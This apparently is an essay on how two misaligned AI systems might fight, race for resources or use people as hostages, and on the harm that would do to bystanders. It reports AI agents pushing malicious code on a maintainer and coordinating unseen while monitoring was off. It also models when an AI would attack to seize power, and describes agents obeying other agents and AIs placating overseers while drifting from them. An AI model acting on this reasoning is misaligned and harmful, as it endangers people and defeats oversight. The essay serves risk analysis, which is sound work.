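The UK government's AI Security Institute reported another case the day before. During the institute's tests of hacking ability, Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model in separate test runs also coordinated through public websites and used accounts that other agents had created.

Neither incident shows that AIs with clashing goals would unite against people. Each OpenAI agent was trying to pass its own test, and one agent's success did not hurt the others, so they had no reason to fight. The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Anderson notes that many details remain unclear, including how much safety training the models had received.

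The incidents do show that agents can find one another and cooperate through channels that people did not intend and failed to notice. A and B would need such channels to make a deal behind people's backs. The incidents are also a reminder that cooperation among AIs can harm outsiders, as conflict can. These cases involved real outsiders and the tests of rivalry did not, but that may only reflect how people use agents today. Companies usually have agents work in teams, and have given them fewer chances to fight.

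In another Anthropic experiment, a group of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 weaknesses in software, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as much computing, measured by the text the agents processed, and searched a wider range of code. In the code that both searched, the group and the separate agents found about as many weaknesses for the same amount of computing, so cooperation did not make the agents dramatically more efficient. Anderson argues that cooperation would help more in a real attack, because a group can do more before the defenders respond.

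OpenAI thinks one cause of the Hugging Face attack was training that taught agents to take orders from a coordinating agent, which may have made them too ready to follow other agents. Training agents to compete has the opposite danger, as Opus 4.7 showed. Anderson doubts that developers yet know how to balance the two. An agent that holds firmly to its own task is harder for a swarm to recruit, but it may also be less willing to let people correct it and more likely to fight agents whose tasks conflict with its own.

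## People killed or harmed as bystanders

A war between A and B could severely harm bystanders even if neither AI wanted anyone dead. The 15 units that each AI stood to lose in the bargaining example did not include people's losses, so a war in which A and B lost very little could still ruin everyone living near them.

### How an indifferent AI chooses a target

Suppose an AI system, B, wants to shut down the main data centre of a rival system, A. Cutting off the region's electricity has a 90 percent chance of working, and sabotaging the data centre's own cables has an 88 percent chance. Cutting off the region would also leave a city's hospitals and water pumps without the electricity they need. B has nothing against the city but gives no weight to harming it, so it cuts off the whole region to improve its chance of success by two percentage points.

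A slight concern for people could change B's choice. If the blackout would kill 5,000 people and B counted each death as a loss of 0.001, the deaths would add up to a loss of 5, and B would sabotage the cables instead. But if sabotage worked only half the time, the blackout's advantage before counting deaths would be 40, and B would still choose it. An AI that cares a little about people might spare them in minor clashes but kill them when the outcome of the war was at stake.

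Human commanders have a legal duty to consider harm to civilians. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) quotes the main rules from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An army may treat a power station that also serves a city as a military target only if the station contributes effectively to military action and disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. These rules allow much harm, and armies often break them. But a commander who ignores them may at least have to answer to a court, an ally or voters, while the AI systems A and B would not.

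### Shared power, networks and supplies

People and AIs already depend on many of the same machines. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon said that drones directly hit two in the United Arab Emirates and that one landed near the third, in Bahrain (Fortune, *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region (Kahn, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026).

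The US military also uses Amazon's cloud, and an Iranian news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because of this military work. The strikes disrupted bank customers, but it is not known whether they affected any military computing. Kahn also quotes a researcher who points out that an attacker can take a data centre offline by destroying some of its cooling equipment, without hitting the computers.

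These outages were mostly an inconvenience, but a longer loss of power can kill. In February 2021, a winter storm left more than four million Texas homes without electricity, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from the cold. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for how states should handle advanced AI, warns that a power grid's large transformers can take years to replace. If A and B destroyed many of these transformers at once, people would go without refrigeration, pumped water and most medical care for far longer than the Texans did.

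Cyberattacks can also spread beyond their targets. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that purely military systems are difficult to hit, and that some cyberattacks are hard to control once they have begun. In 2017, Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya against Ukraine, but most of its victims had no part in the conflict. The program spread to companies around the world, stopped work at ports run by the shipping firm Maersk, and did about $10 billion of damage by the US government's estimate.

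A superintelligence could presumably aim more precisely than those hackers did. But that would take effort, and B would have a reason to make it only if the spread threatened its own machines or revealed its plans.

### What people need and machines do not

A war could make a region unlivable for people by polluting its air and water, ruining its harvests or pushing temperatures outside the narrow range people need. The data centres there could keep working as long as they had electricity, cooling and spare parts.

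Human enemies have sometimes limited a danger because it threatened both of them. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, partly because the fallout was reaching their own populations. Two warring AI systems would agree to a similar ban if a weapon's side effects damaged their machines. For example, thick smoke would dim both systems' solar panels, so each might want to avoid large fires. Neither would have that reason to avoid a pollutant that harmed only living things.

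In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger distinguish several kinds of war between AIs, including cyber war, a long economic struggle and open fighting. They consider open fighting the most dangerous for people because its indirect effects could reach the whole planet. They compare it to a nuclear war between superpowers, which would bring fallout and failed harvests to countries that had stayed out of it.

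### Too fast to flee or mediate

People caught in a conflict between two AI systems might have neither enough time to leave nor anyone to appeal to. Goldstein points out that AIs may decide far faster than people can, and that hurried decisions contain more errors. In some human conflicts, people have had more time to act. In September 1939, Britain moved about 1.5 million people, mostly children, out of its cities in three days. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted thirteen days, which gave Kennedy and Khrushchev time to exchange letters and agree on terms.

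Speed could also help the AIs stop fighting. Two systems that can plan a war in a minute can negotiate a truce just as quickly, and the physical part of a war would still take time because AI control wouldn't make trucks and aircraft move faster. The danger is greatest for attacks that travel through networks, where the damage may be complete before anybody knows that a war has started.

### Goldstein on the limits of war

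Many wars stay limited because both sides recognise the same boundaries, such as a river, a border, or the distinction between soldiers and civilians or between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein and the economist Thomas Schelling call these Schelling points, or focal points.

Goldstein illustrates the problem with a simple game. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets 0.4. If both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Let p be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 0.4p, and fighting without limits is worth 0.3p + 0.1(1 − p), so a side should hold back only if p is more than 0.5. Both sides prefer the limited war, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to, and focal points create that expectation.

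According to Goldstein, focal points work best when each side can reciprocate. A government spares enemy cities partly so that the enemy will spare its own. In a war between AIs and people, the AIs might have no civilians, cities or territory to spare in return. Their data centres may also be in human cities, so people could not attack the AIs without killing other people. Goldstein suggests making the two sides more symmetrical, for instance by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica or publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of AI computers.

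The argument applies only partly to a war between A and B. Because they resemble each other, each could offer to spare the other's chip factories or backup copies, so they might limit their war more easily than either could limit a war with people. But those limits would cover what the AIs value, which doesn't include cities, since neither A nor B loses anything when one is destroyed.

Two powers can limit a war without protecting the people who live where they fight. Schelling's example of geographical restraint, which Goldstein repeats, is the Korean War, in which China and the United States fought only in Korea and left each other's territory alone. The war still probably killed more than a million Korean civilians. A and B might similarly spare each other's core regions and fight over the land between them, where the farmers live.

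An agreement to limit fighting might still protect people by accident. If two AIs agreed not to attack data centres, a city with a data centre would be safer than one without. Goldstein's analysis covers only AIs of roughly human power. Much stronger AIs could hurt people without a war, and Goldstein compares them to humans who step on anthills.

### Why rivalry might cause early attacks

An AI that plans to seize power has a reason to wait, because it can use the time to gather resources and correct its mistakes. Some writers on AI risk argue that rivals weaken this reason, because every month of waiting may bring another AI with different goals, and so another potential enemy.

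Suppose an AI has a chance P of defeating people, and would then have to win a contest among N equally strong AIs, counting itself. Its chance of final victory is P / N. Assume that P is 1 percent today and that no other AI exists yet. The best time to attack depends on which of the two numbers grows faster:

| Years of waiting | P doubles each year, N grows by half | P grows by half, N doubles each year |
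|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.2% |

The AI should wait if the growth rates are those in the middle column, but attack at once if they are those in the last column, even though it will almost certainly fail. An AI with weaker prospects has less to lose by acting early, so this kind of rivalry could produce a series of clumsy attacks by AIs that expect to be overtaken.

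A failed attack can still kill many people. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a young AI under time pressure would choose simpler and more brutal methods, whereas one with better technology might take over without killing anyone. They assumed that about a hundred teams were within two years of one another, so a new AI would appear about every seven days. Today there are fewer leading companies, and Cotra estimates that they are a few months apart, so the first AI might have more time to choose a less destructive plan.

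Early failures could also save people by warning them. A slow takeover with many competitors would probably involve sabotage, failed escapes and AIs informing on one another, all of which people could notice. People may or may not act on such warnings. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody directly, but it helped stop new reactor orders in the United States. Most countries were still unprepared for the coronavirus that spread in 2020, despite the SARS outbreak of 2003. An AI might even encourage a rival to launch an attack that was bound to fail, so that alarmed people would slow the development of new competitors.

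The model leaves out deals between AIs. An AI that expected newer AIs to offer it a share of the world would have less reason to gamble. The model also treats being overtaken as a total loss, which fits an AI whose goal requires control of everything but not one with a modest goal.

### The advantage of striking first

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, AI safety researcher Seth Herd assumes that developers succeed in making AIs that follow orders, and that many people come to own one capable of improving itself. Any owner could tell their AI to hide, grow stronger and attack. Herd describes this as a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players, in which the first to attack probably wins. Decent owners would hesitate to risk mass deaths, so the most ruthless owner would tend to attack first.

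A reader objects that if the first attack wins so easily, a well-meaning group could use the same ability early on to stop anyone else from building dangerous AIs. Herd replies that such an act could succeed but still be difficult and bloody, and that people might delay it until it would be even bloodier. Herd also thinks that a handful of AIs under a few governments could coexist for a time, as nine nuclear powers have.

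If A and B are misaligned, no owner's scruples could delay an attack, so either might strike as soon as it saw an advantage. However, Fearon's doubt that such an advantage often causes war by itself still applies, and Herd's argument holds only if the advantage is close to decisive.

### Estimates of deaths from AI takeover

There is no good estimate of how many people a war among AIs would kill. The closest figures are for AI takeover, in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. In Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average and would have a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

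Extinction accounts for 25 percentage points of the expected death toll. In the other 75 percent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds 0.75 × 35, or about 26 points. The largest cause is the AIs' later industrial growth, followed by the seizure of power itself. If industrial growth does not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the seizure of power to kill around 25 percent of people on average, though the toll could be anywhere from almost nobody to most of humanity. A deliberate wish to kill people contributes much less.

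John Clark Levin, who writes about the future of AI, thinks superintelligence will probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Levin gives a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent of people, a 29 percent chance that it leaves no survivors or only a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, and an 8 percent chance of anything in between. If a takeover happens, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of 50 percent.

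Levin argues that an AI destroying people's habitat would rarely kill billions and leave the rest alone, mainly because people would fight back. The AI would then either lose or decide to remove them as a threat. Levin also argues that societies fail suddenly. For example, hospitals limit deaths in an epidemic until they are full, and armies protect civilians until they are beaten.

Very little of this concerns war among AIs. Greenblatt mentions that having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that one would benefit from mass deaths, and that failed attempts to take power could kill many people. Levin's estimate treats the AI as a single opponent. AIs A and B might also fight to a draw. Neither set of numbers covers that outcome, because neither AI would have taken over.

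In that case, A and B would be preoccupied with each other and might never get round to removing people, so a partial death toll seems more likely than Levin allows. The Second World War, for example, killed about 3 percent of the world's population. But Levin's point about sudden failure still applies fully, because hospitals and food supplies would break down in the same way whether or not anyone attacked them deliberately.

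### AIs may need what people need

One reply is that A and B would avoid wrecking systems they rely on. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself. People run the power stations, and the advanced chips in data centres last only about five to seven years. Replacing them takes a worldwide chain of specialised firms whose engineers learn much of their craft on the job. An AI could practise this work before attacking, but people would probably notice it learning to run its own chip industry.

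A reader responds that the article overlooks ways an AI could get around these problems if it tried. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how long AIs will depend on people. Lee, a technology journalist, thinks AIs may always need people. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers it plausible that AIs could survive and multiply on their own within five to ten years.

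Even while AIs depend on the electricity grid, that dependence restrains two rival AIs less than it would restrain one. If A and B use separate grids, B can attack A's and keep its own power. If they share a grid, the one with larger reserves can still gain by cutting it. Suppose B has fuel for a month and A has fuel for a week. B can shut off the electricity, wait until A fails and then restore the supply, but a hospital with three days of fuel will close before then. Economic dependence did not prevent war between Britain and Germany, which were among each other's largest trading partners in 1913 and fought each other the following year.

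### A quick and narrow fight

AIs might also fight so quickly that people hardly notice. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer, expects a superintelligence to study its rival in secret and then destroy it in a single strike lasting perhaps seconds. Researchers would notice only that an advanced AI had stopped working. Destroying an AI should take much less force than destroying humanity, because the attacker only needs to reach certain computers and backups.

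An AI war that ended with the first strike would be the least harmful kind for bystanders, but the strike would have to succeed completely. If the target has backups in many countries, some of them disconnected from any network, the attacker has to damage many physical sites at once, and those sites may share buildings and power lines with people. If one backup survives, the war continues and the attacker has lost the advantage of surprise. A. Nobody lists infrastructure and public service failures among the likely signs of such a war, and expects the winner to turn on people afterwards so that they cannot build another rival.

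People could make a fight between AIs more likely to stay narrow by keeping their own systems separate from the AIs'. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centres in remote places, so that an attack on them would not endanger cities. That would protect people from bombs and fires, but if a remote data centre were connected to the national grid, an attacker would still have a reason to shut the grid down.

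## Races for resources that people need

Two misaligned AI systems could do people great harm without attacking anyone. If one gathers land, electricity and minerals more slowly than the other, it may later be too weak to defend itself, so each has a reason to keep up. In doing so, they could use up the farmland and water that people need to live, and destroy the mild climate they depend on.

### What it costs to spare people

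Even an AI with no rival might take resources that people need. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI indifferent to people would use every energy source within reach, including living things. Soares says, roughly and from memory, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land releases about ten times the energy that the land gets from a day's sunlight.

Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment, replied in the comments that an AI would gain almost nothing from killing people. Christiano guesses that it would increase the resources an AI could eventually have by between a trillionth and a billionth. The main disadvantage of sparing people is delay, because an AI that kept the Earth livable would have to build its industry more slowly. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. For an AI that expected to use the stars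 for a billion years, a month is about a ten-billionth of that time.

This calculation changes when an AI has rivals. If all AIs move a few days faster, they gain almost nothing in the long run, but one AI that moves a few days faster than the others may end up with a much larger share of the resources. Christiano therefore thought that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover, ahead of the AIs' indifference to people.

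Suppose, as an illustration, that two AI systems, A and B, start with equal resources and each doubles them every 30 days by building robots that build more robots. A then pauses its growth to protect people, while B does not. After a pause of d days, A has 2^(−d/30) times as much as B. Both then grow at the same rate again, so A never recovers the lost share.

| Length of A's pause | A's share if resources double every 30 days | A's share if resources double every 3 years |
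|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 3 days | 48% | just under 50% |
| 30 days | 33% | 49.5% |
| 90 days | 11% | 48.6% |

When growth is this fast, A loses a third of its share by delaying a month, while a lone AI would lose almost nothing. If B could use a two-to-one advantage to conquer A, the same delay might lead A to lose everything. The energy in living things, ten days' worth of sunlight, is negligible to an AI with billions of years of sunlight ahead of it, but it might matter in a race decided by days.

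The argument depends heavily on the speed of growth. The world economy now takes more than twenty years to double, and at that pace a month's pause would barely change the shares. Robots could presumably build robots much faster than people build factories, but mines, foundries and power stations also take time to build. A doubling time of 30 days favours the argument, but nobody knows how realistic it is.

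Soares doubts that a race for resources would last long, because he expects that one AI could quickly get far ahead of the others. The winner would then have no rivals and could spare the remaining people while giving up almost nothing. Whether it did would depend on whether it cared about them.

In a long race, the greatest danger to people might be heat. Christiano thinks the climate damage from rapid industrial growth matters far more than the energy an AI could get from plants and animals. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If the AIs started with 20 terawatts of nuclear power and doubled it every 30 days, they would be releasing about 80,000 terawatts of heat after a year. Each AI might want to stop before its own machines overheated, but harvests would fail well before the machines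 reached that point.

### When an AI may lose its territory

A race can also undo the restraint that Thompson expects from a patient AI. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, B takes only part of the miners' zinc because it wants more later. With the numbers used earlier, B holds back if its discount factor is at least 0.5, but that calculation assumes B will still control the mine later.

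Suppose B's discount factor is 0.95, but B has only a 50 percent chance of keeping its territory in each period. It then values a unit of zinc in the next period at 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 units today. This is below the threshold, so B takes everything it can from the miners.

| B's chance of keeping its territory each period | Effective discount factor | Value of skimming | Value of stealing everything once |
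|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 120 | 48 |
| 80% | 0.76 | 25 | 16.3 |
| 50% | 0.475 | 11.4 | 11.8 |

B's goal and its patience are the same in every row. Only the danger from A has changed.

Mancur Olson, from whom Thompson takes the idea of an encompassing interest, described the same problem among human rulers. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) distinguishes roving bandits, who rob a place and move on, from a stationary bandit, who settles and takes a regular share as tax. Roving bandits leave people no reason to produce anything that others could steal. A stationary bandit has an encompassing interest in what people produce, so he has a reason to keep order. Olson got the idea from reading about a Chinese warlord of the 1920s whose subjects preferred his rule to raids by roving bandits.

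However, a stationary bandit who expects to be gone soon behaves much like a roving one. Olson's rule is that such a ruler gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield during the rest of his reign. Suppose a village pump brings in 6 a year in tax and is worth 40 as scrap. A ruler who expects to stay for ten years would leave the pump alone, because he would collect 60 in tax. One who expects to stay for three years would collect only 18, so he would take it. AcaWiki's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, a summary of Olson's article, lists war and succession crises among the things that shorten how long a ruler can expect to stay.

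Rivalry between A and B therefore both protects and endangers the miners. It gives them somewhere to go, which makes robbing them less profitable, but it also makes B less sure of its future income. If all the miners could leave, stealing everything would be worth 10 to B and skimming would be worth 11.4, so B would keep skimming even with a 50 percent chance of losing its territory each period. If only some could leave, as in the table, B would rob the miners. Rivalry is most dangerous for people who cannot leave land that both AIs want.

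Secure control would not guarantee good treatment either. The economist Tyler Cowen objects in *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that Olson treats rulers as profit maximisers, which describes Stalin and Mao poorly. A is similar because it wants records of approval and would gain little from a thriving zinc industry. Even with no rival, it might prefer to clear the miners away and build data centres.

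An insecure ruler may also destroy resources it cannot use, to keep them from an enemy. In 1942, after Japan had conquered Burma, the British authorities in Bengal removed rice from coastal districts and confiscated tens of thousands of boats so that an invading army could not use them. Many villagers had relied on those boats to fish and move food. In 1943, a famine killed perhaps three million people in the province. Historians disagree about how much the British policy contributed, because a cyclone, the loss of Burmese rice and wartime inflation also drove up food prices.

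### Refusing to produce for an insecure AI

Thompson argues that when many AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc, people can withhold their surplus until an AI pays in advance. But the insecurity that makes theft attractive also makes paying in advance less attractive. In the earlier example, the AI paid if its discount factor for the wait was at least 0.6. If B has a 50 percent chance of losing the mine before the zinc arrives, its effective discount factor is again 0.475, so it does not pay.

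B also has less reason to trust the miners. In Thompson's model, they keep their promise only because B could come back and rob them. If A controls the mine by then, the miners can keep the payment without delivering anything. B would foresee this and might refuse to pay even if it were patient enough.

Thompson expects that an AI that does not pay will ignore the miners, because it could gain more by using its energy, computing power and attention elsewhere than by robbing people who have almost nothing. That is a good reason not to raid a barn for a few sacks of grain, but people who live at subsistence still occupy land and use water. If B wants their field for a factory, it gains by clearing them off it even if they have no grain to take.

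Thompson's suggestion of paying an AI to limit its damage may also fail in a race, because people would have to compensate the AI for falling behind. Thompson argues that the greater the harm, the more reason people have to find a way to pay, but a stronger reason to pay doesn't increase what they own. In the first example, A loses nearly 2 percent of everything the two AIs own by pausing for three days. If the AIs already owned most of the world, people might have nothing worth that much to offer.

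### Companies that outgrow their customers

People could lose resources more slowly through competition, without a war or any plan to harm them. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies automating themselves. Software that assists managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that adopt it make deals faster than those that don't. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other in materials, construction, electricity and robots, until together they can operate without people. Critch calls this network the production web.

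The companies sell people very cheap goods, so courts that judge firms by their effect on consumers have few objections. Regulators lose track of the companies once these trade in purely digital currencies. By the time people agree that the companies are dangerous, people rely on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need to survive but machines do not.

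Critch then changes the details, but the ending is always the same. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones and eventually relax their own. Critch compares this pattern to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to hold back one member. Similarly, correcting a single company's AI would achieve little if a competitor took over its role, so Critch wants to weaken the competitive pressure as well.

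*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives a more specific account of how people would run out of food. In its scenario, robots with legal rights do nearly all the work and outnumber human voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing crops, so landowners stop farming, and fewer and fewer people can afford a meal. Some protest violently, and the robots kill them. Most of the rest starve within a few years after farming ends, although nobody set out to exterminate them.

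Markets have pushed people off farmland before. In the Scottish Highlands in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, many landlords evicted tenant farmers because sheep brought in more money. Landlords could do this without hating their tenants, and a kinder landlord with large debts might have had to sell to a harsher one. But most of the evicted families had somewhere to go, such as the coast, Glasgow or Canada, and employers there wanted their labour. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, markets push people off farmland in more and more regions at once, and nobody needs human workers.

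Christiano objected in the comments on Critch's post that the story works only if the individual AIs are misaligned. Competition explains why companies would produce a great deal, but not why their output would stop reaching people. A company whose AI served its shareholders would automate just as fast and produce just as much, but it would spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. It could also warn its board about where the competition was leading.

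Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his example, an AI chief executive might at first consult its board regularly. The board would find that these meetings slowed the company down and tell the AI to stop holding them, even if the AI warned that it would then follow the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but a company that was the only one to keep them would fall behind. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its board content while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment, and is what alignment research is supposed to prevent.

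This disagreement is partly about words and partly about how much looking after people puts a competitor at a disadvantage. Critch thinks that companies with no aim except to acquire more would quickly overtake companies with other values. Christiano thinks the disadvantage would be tiny, because a company can grow as fast as its competitors and still give the results to its owners. His argument is more convincing for companies whose AIs are well aligned. But A and B are misaligned from the beginning, so his objection gives no reason to think that the people living beside them would be safe. If anything, it shows that competition is most dangerous in the case this report considers.

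### Selection for selfish AIs

Critch claims that competition would select for the most acquisitive companies. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has argued more generally that natural selection will shape AIs. Natural selection requires variation, later versions that resemble earlier ones, and some variants that spread faster than others. AIs already meet these conditions, because developers make many different models, build new ones from old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

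Hendrycks expects the successful AIs to be selfish, meaning they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a competitor tells its AI only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The second AI has more options and will probably make more money, so other companies will imitate it. After many rounds of imitation, the most common AIs might be those that gave people the least.

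In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that people have so far decided which AIs get copied, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Breeders can select for obedience and gentleness, even when they compete fiercely with one another. Boudry emphasises in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the outcome therefore depends on what the breeders want and who controls reproduction. However, Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AIs that "go feral", meaning that they reproduce on their own and compete without human control.

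A and B are feral in this sense, since they build their own machines and copies. Boudry would probably doubt that such AIs are likely to arise. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) criticises the common argument that AIs will seek power because resources and survival help with almost any goal. Boudry thinks this argument rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are linked. These doubts are mainly about whether A and B will ever exist, rather than what would happen if they did.

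Selection might still have little time to act on the competing AIs. Suppose A and B start with equal resources, and caring for people makes A grow 1 percent more slowly, so that A doubles every 30.3 days and B every 30. After a year, A would still have 48 percent of the total. After ten years, its share would fall to about 30 percent, but by then each AI would have doubled about 120 times, which is impossible on one planet. In a short race, an AI would therefore lose little by making a small, steady concession to people, but much more by pausing for a long time.

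Computers can also copy a goal exactly and check the copies for errors, so A's goal need not change as A spreads. Selection among many AIs could change which goals are common without making each AI more selfish over time.

### Hanson's race for the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson works out what happens when selection has almost unlimited time and space. He considers a civilisation that spreads from star to star by sending out small ships he calls seeds. Nobody enforces ownership of unclaimed stars, so the first seed to reach a star keeps it and uses its resources to launch more seeds.

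Suppose each colony at the edge of this expansion launches 1,000 seeds and two of them survive to found new colonies. The number of colonies then doubles with each generation. A colony could give up some of this growth for speed, for example by launching fewer but faster seeds, and its descendants would claim the next stars first. Others would have to do the same to stay at the front. This would continue until the colonies had traded all their growth for speed and only one seed from each survived on average.

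Hanson compares the resulting wave of colonisation to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists at the front come to value whatever keeps them there, and those who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. Neither group has any use for resources that cannot support rapid growth. Hanson suggests such a wave might have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago and missed the Earth.

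The comparison suggests that location might matter a great deal for people living beside A and B. Flat, sunny farmland near a power line would be taken in a race to build factories, while a steep valley with no minerals might be left alone. People in the valley could still suffer if the race changed the climate or dried up their river.

Hanson's result requires that colonists have varied or changeable preferences and that the race last long enough for selection to determine who is at the front. Two AIs on one planet do not meet these conditions. Hanson also leaves property rights and coordination among colonies to later research.

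Another reply is that a patient colonist can race as hard as everyone else and pursue its real goals only when nothing is left to claim. Instructions to build happy societies later would add almost nothing to a seed's weight. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would fall only a hundredth of a light year behind over a journey of ten billion light years, so kind civilisations might end up with as much of the universe as greedy ones. But this strategy does not protect the inhabitants of the places the colonists pass through, even if it protects the colonists' goals. If A cared about people but raced as B does in order to help them later, it would do the same damage to their farmland now.

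### Agreeing to leave land alone

Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that the behaviour of future colonists depends on how strongly they coordinate. A and B have good reason to coordinate, because racing is wasteful. Suppose each has 50 units of resources and they compete for another 100, divided in proportion to what each spends on the race. If B spends 25, A does best by also spending 25, and vice versa. Each then wins 50 and finishes with 75. If they had agreed at the start to split the 100 equally, each would have finished with 100.

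A and B could also agree to slow down together. If both pause for 30 days, each keeps its 50 percent share and loses only the month. Protecting people puts an AI at a disadvantage if it does so alone, but not if its rival does the same. In Anthropic's test with the crowded job queue, agents that had no way to make such an agreement jammed a system they all needed.

Land is easier to set aside than many other resources, because each AI could watch the reserved area by satellite and see whether the other was building there. Rivals have made a similar agreement before. In 1959, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries agreed to use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes and to put territorial claims on hold. The treaty lasted through the Cold War and is still in force. But its members had little use for the ice, and AIs would find farmland, rivers and warm coasts much harder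 to give up. An AI that pulled far ahead could also demand that its rival renegotiate.

A deal between the AIs might also leave people nothing, like the 1494 deal in which Spain and Portugal agreed on a line dividing lands outside Europe between them. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives a later example, the Scramble for Africa, in which European states divided the continent among themselves and extracted its labour and resources. Their negotiations helped prevent a war between Europeans but made it easier to conquer Africa.

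### How much concern would be enough

An AI might want people to keep some land if it cared about them even slightly. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend much more on preserving nature or helping aliens. An AI might have similarly messy preferences, including some small concern for the civilisation that made it. Redwood Research adds that other powerful beings, such as aliens the AI met later, might offer it something in return for keeping people alive.

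Soares thinks that making an AI care even a little about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. An AI might also care about something that resembles human welfare at first but leads to a very different outcome once the AI can reshape the world. For instance, it might value human faces and replace people with something that displayed more faces. Neither Soares nor Christiano has direct evidence about such an AI that would settle their disagreement.

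An AI may prefer that people survive but be unwilling to give up the resources needed to keep them alive. Similarly, a shopper who slightly prefers apples to peaches may never buy an apple if peaches are a little cheaper. The concern for people that Christiano describes is more like a small budget of resources that the AI would spend on them.

But an AI willing to give up some resources to keep people alive might still sacrifice them during a race. Suppose A would give up at most a millionth of its resources to protect people. If A had no rival and would lose a ten-billionth of its resources by waiting a month, it would accept the delay, because the loss is ten thousand times smaller than its limit. In the race with B, A would lose about 3.5 percent of its share by pausing for three days. That is roughly 35,000 times its limit, so A would sacrifice people rather than pause.

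An agreement between the AIs could make this slight concern helpful to people again. If A and B settled their boundaries and trusted the deal, neither would lose its share by slowing down, so A could keep part of its territory livable even if the agreement didn't mention people. But the AIs would have to reach it before the race destroyed the farmland and water that people need.

If no agreement came in time, A might look for an option that would set it back less than pausing. It could keep a few thousand people in a sealed shelter with their own air and food, and continue building over everyone else's fields.

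## People as hostages and bargaining chips

An AI that cares slightly about people might set some land aside for them, but its concern can also put them in danger. A rival AI that does not care about people can threaten them to win concessions from the first.

### How the threat works

Suppose training left A with some concern for people as well as its goal of storing records of approval. A holds a mine worth 6 to each AI. B announces that it will poison a city's water unless A hands over the mine. A values the city's safety at 10, and poisoning the water would leave B worse off by 1.

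If A is sure that B will carry out its threat to poison the water, A gives up the mine, because it would lose 6 by giving up the mine and 10 if B poisoned the water. If A thinks the chance is only 50 percent, it expects to lose 0.5 × 10 = 5 by refusing, so it keeps the mine. A gives up the mine once it thinks the chance is above 60 percent. If A valued people at 0, B could not pressure A by threatening to poison the water, and B would lose 1 by doing it.

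B's threats can work even if A cares very little about each person, because B can threaten many people at once. If A values each person at a hundred-thousandth of a unit, it values a city of a million people at 10 units. A ceiling on A's concern would weaken such threats. If A would give up at most 0.5 units to save any number of people, B could demand no more than that, and would rarely gain from making a threat if carrying it out would lose B 1 unit.

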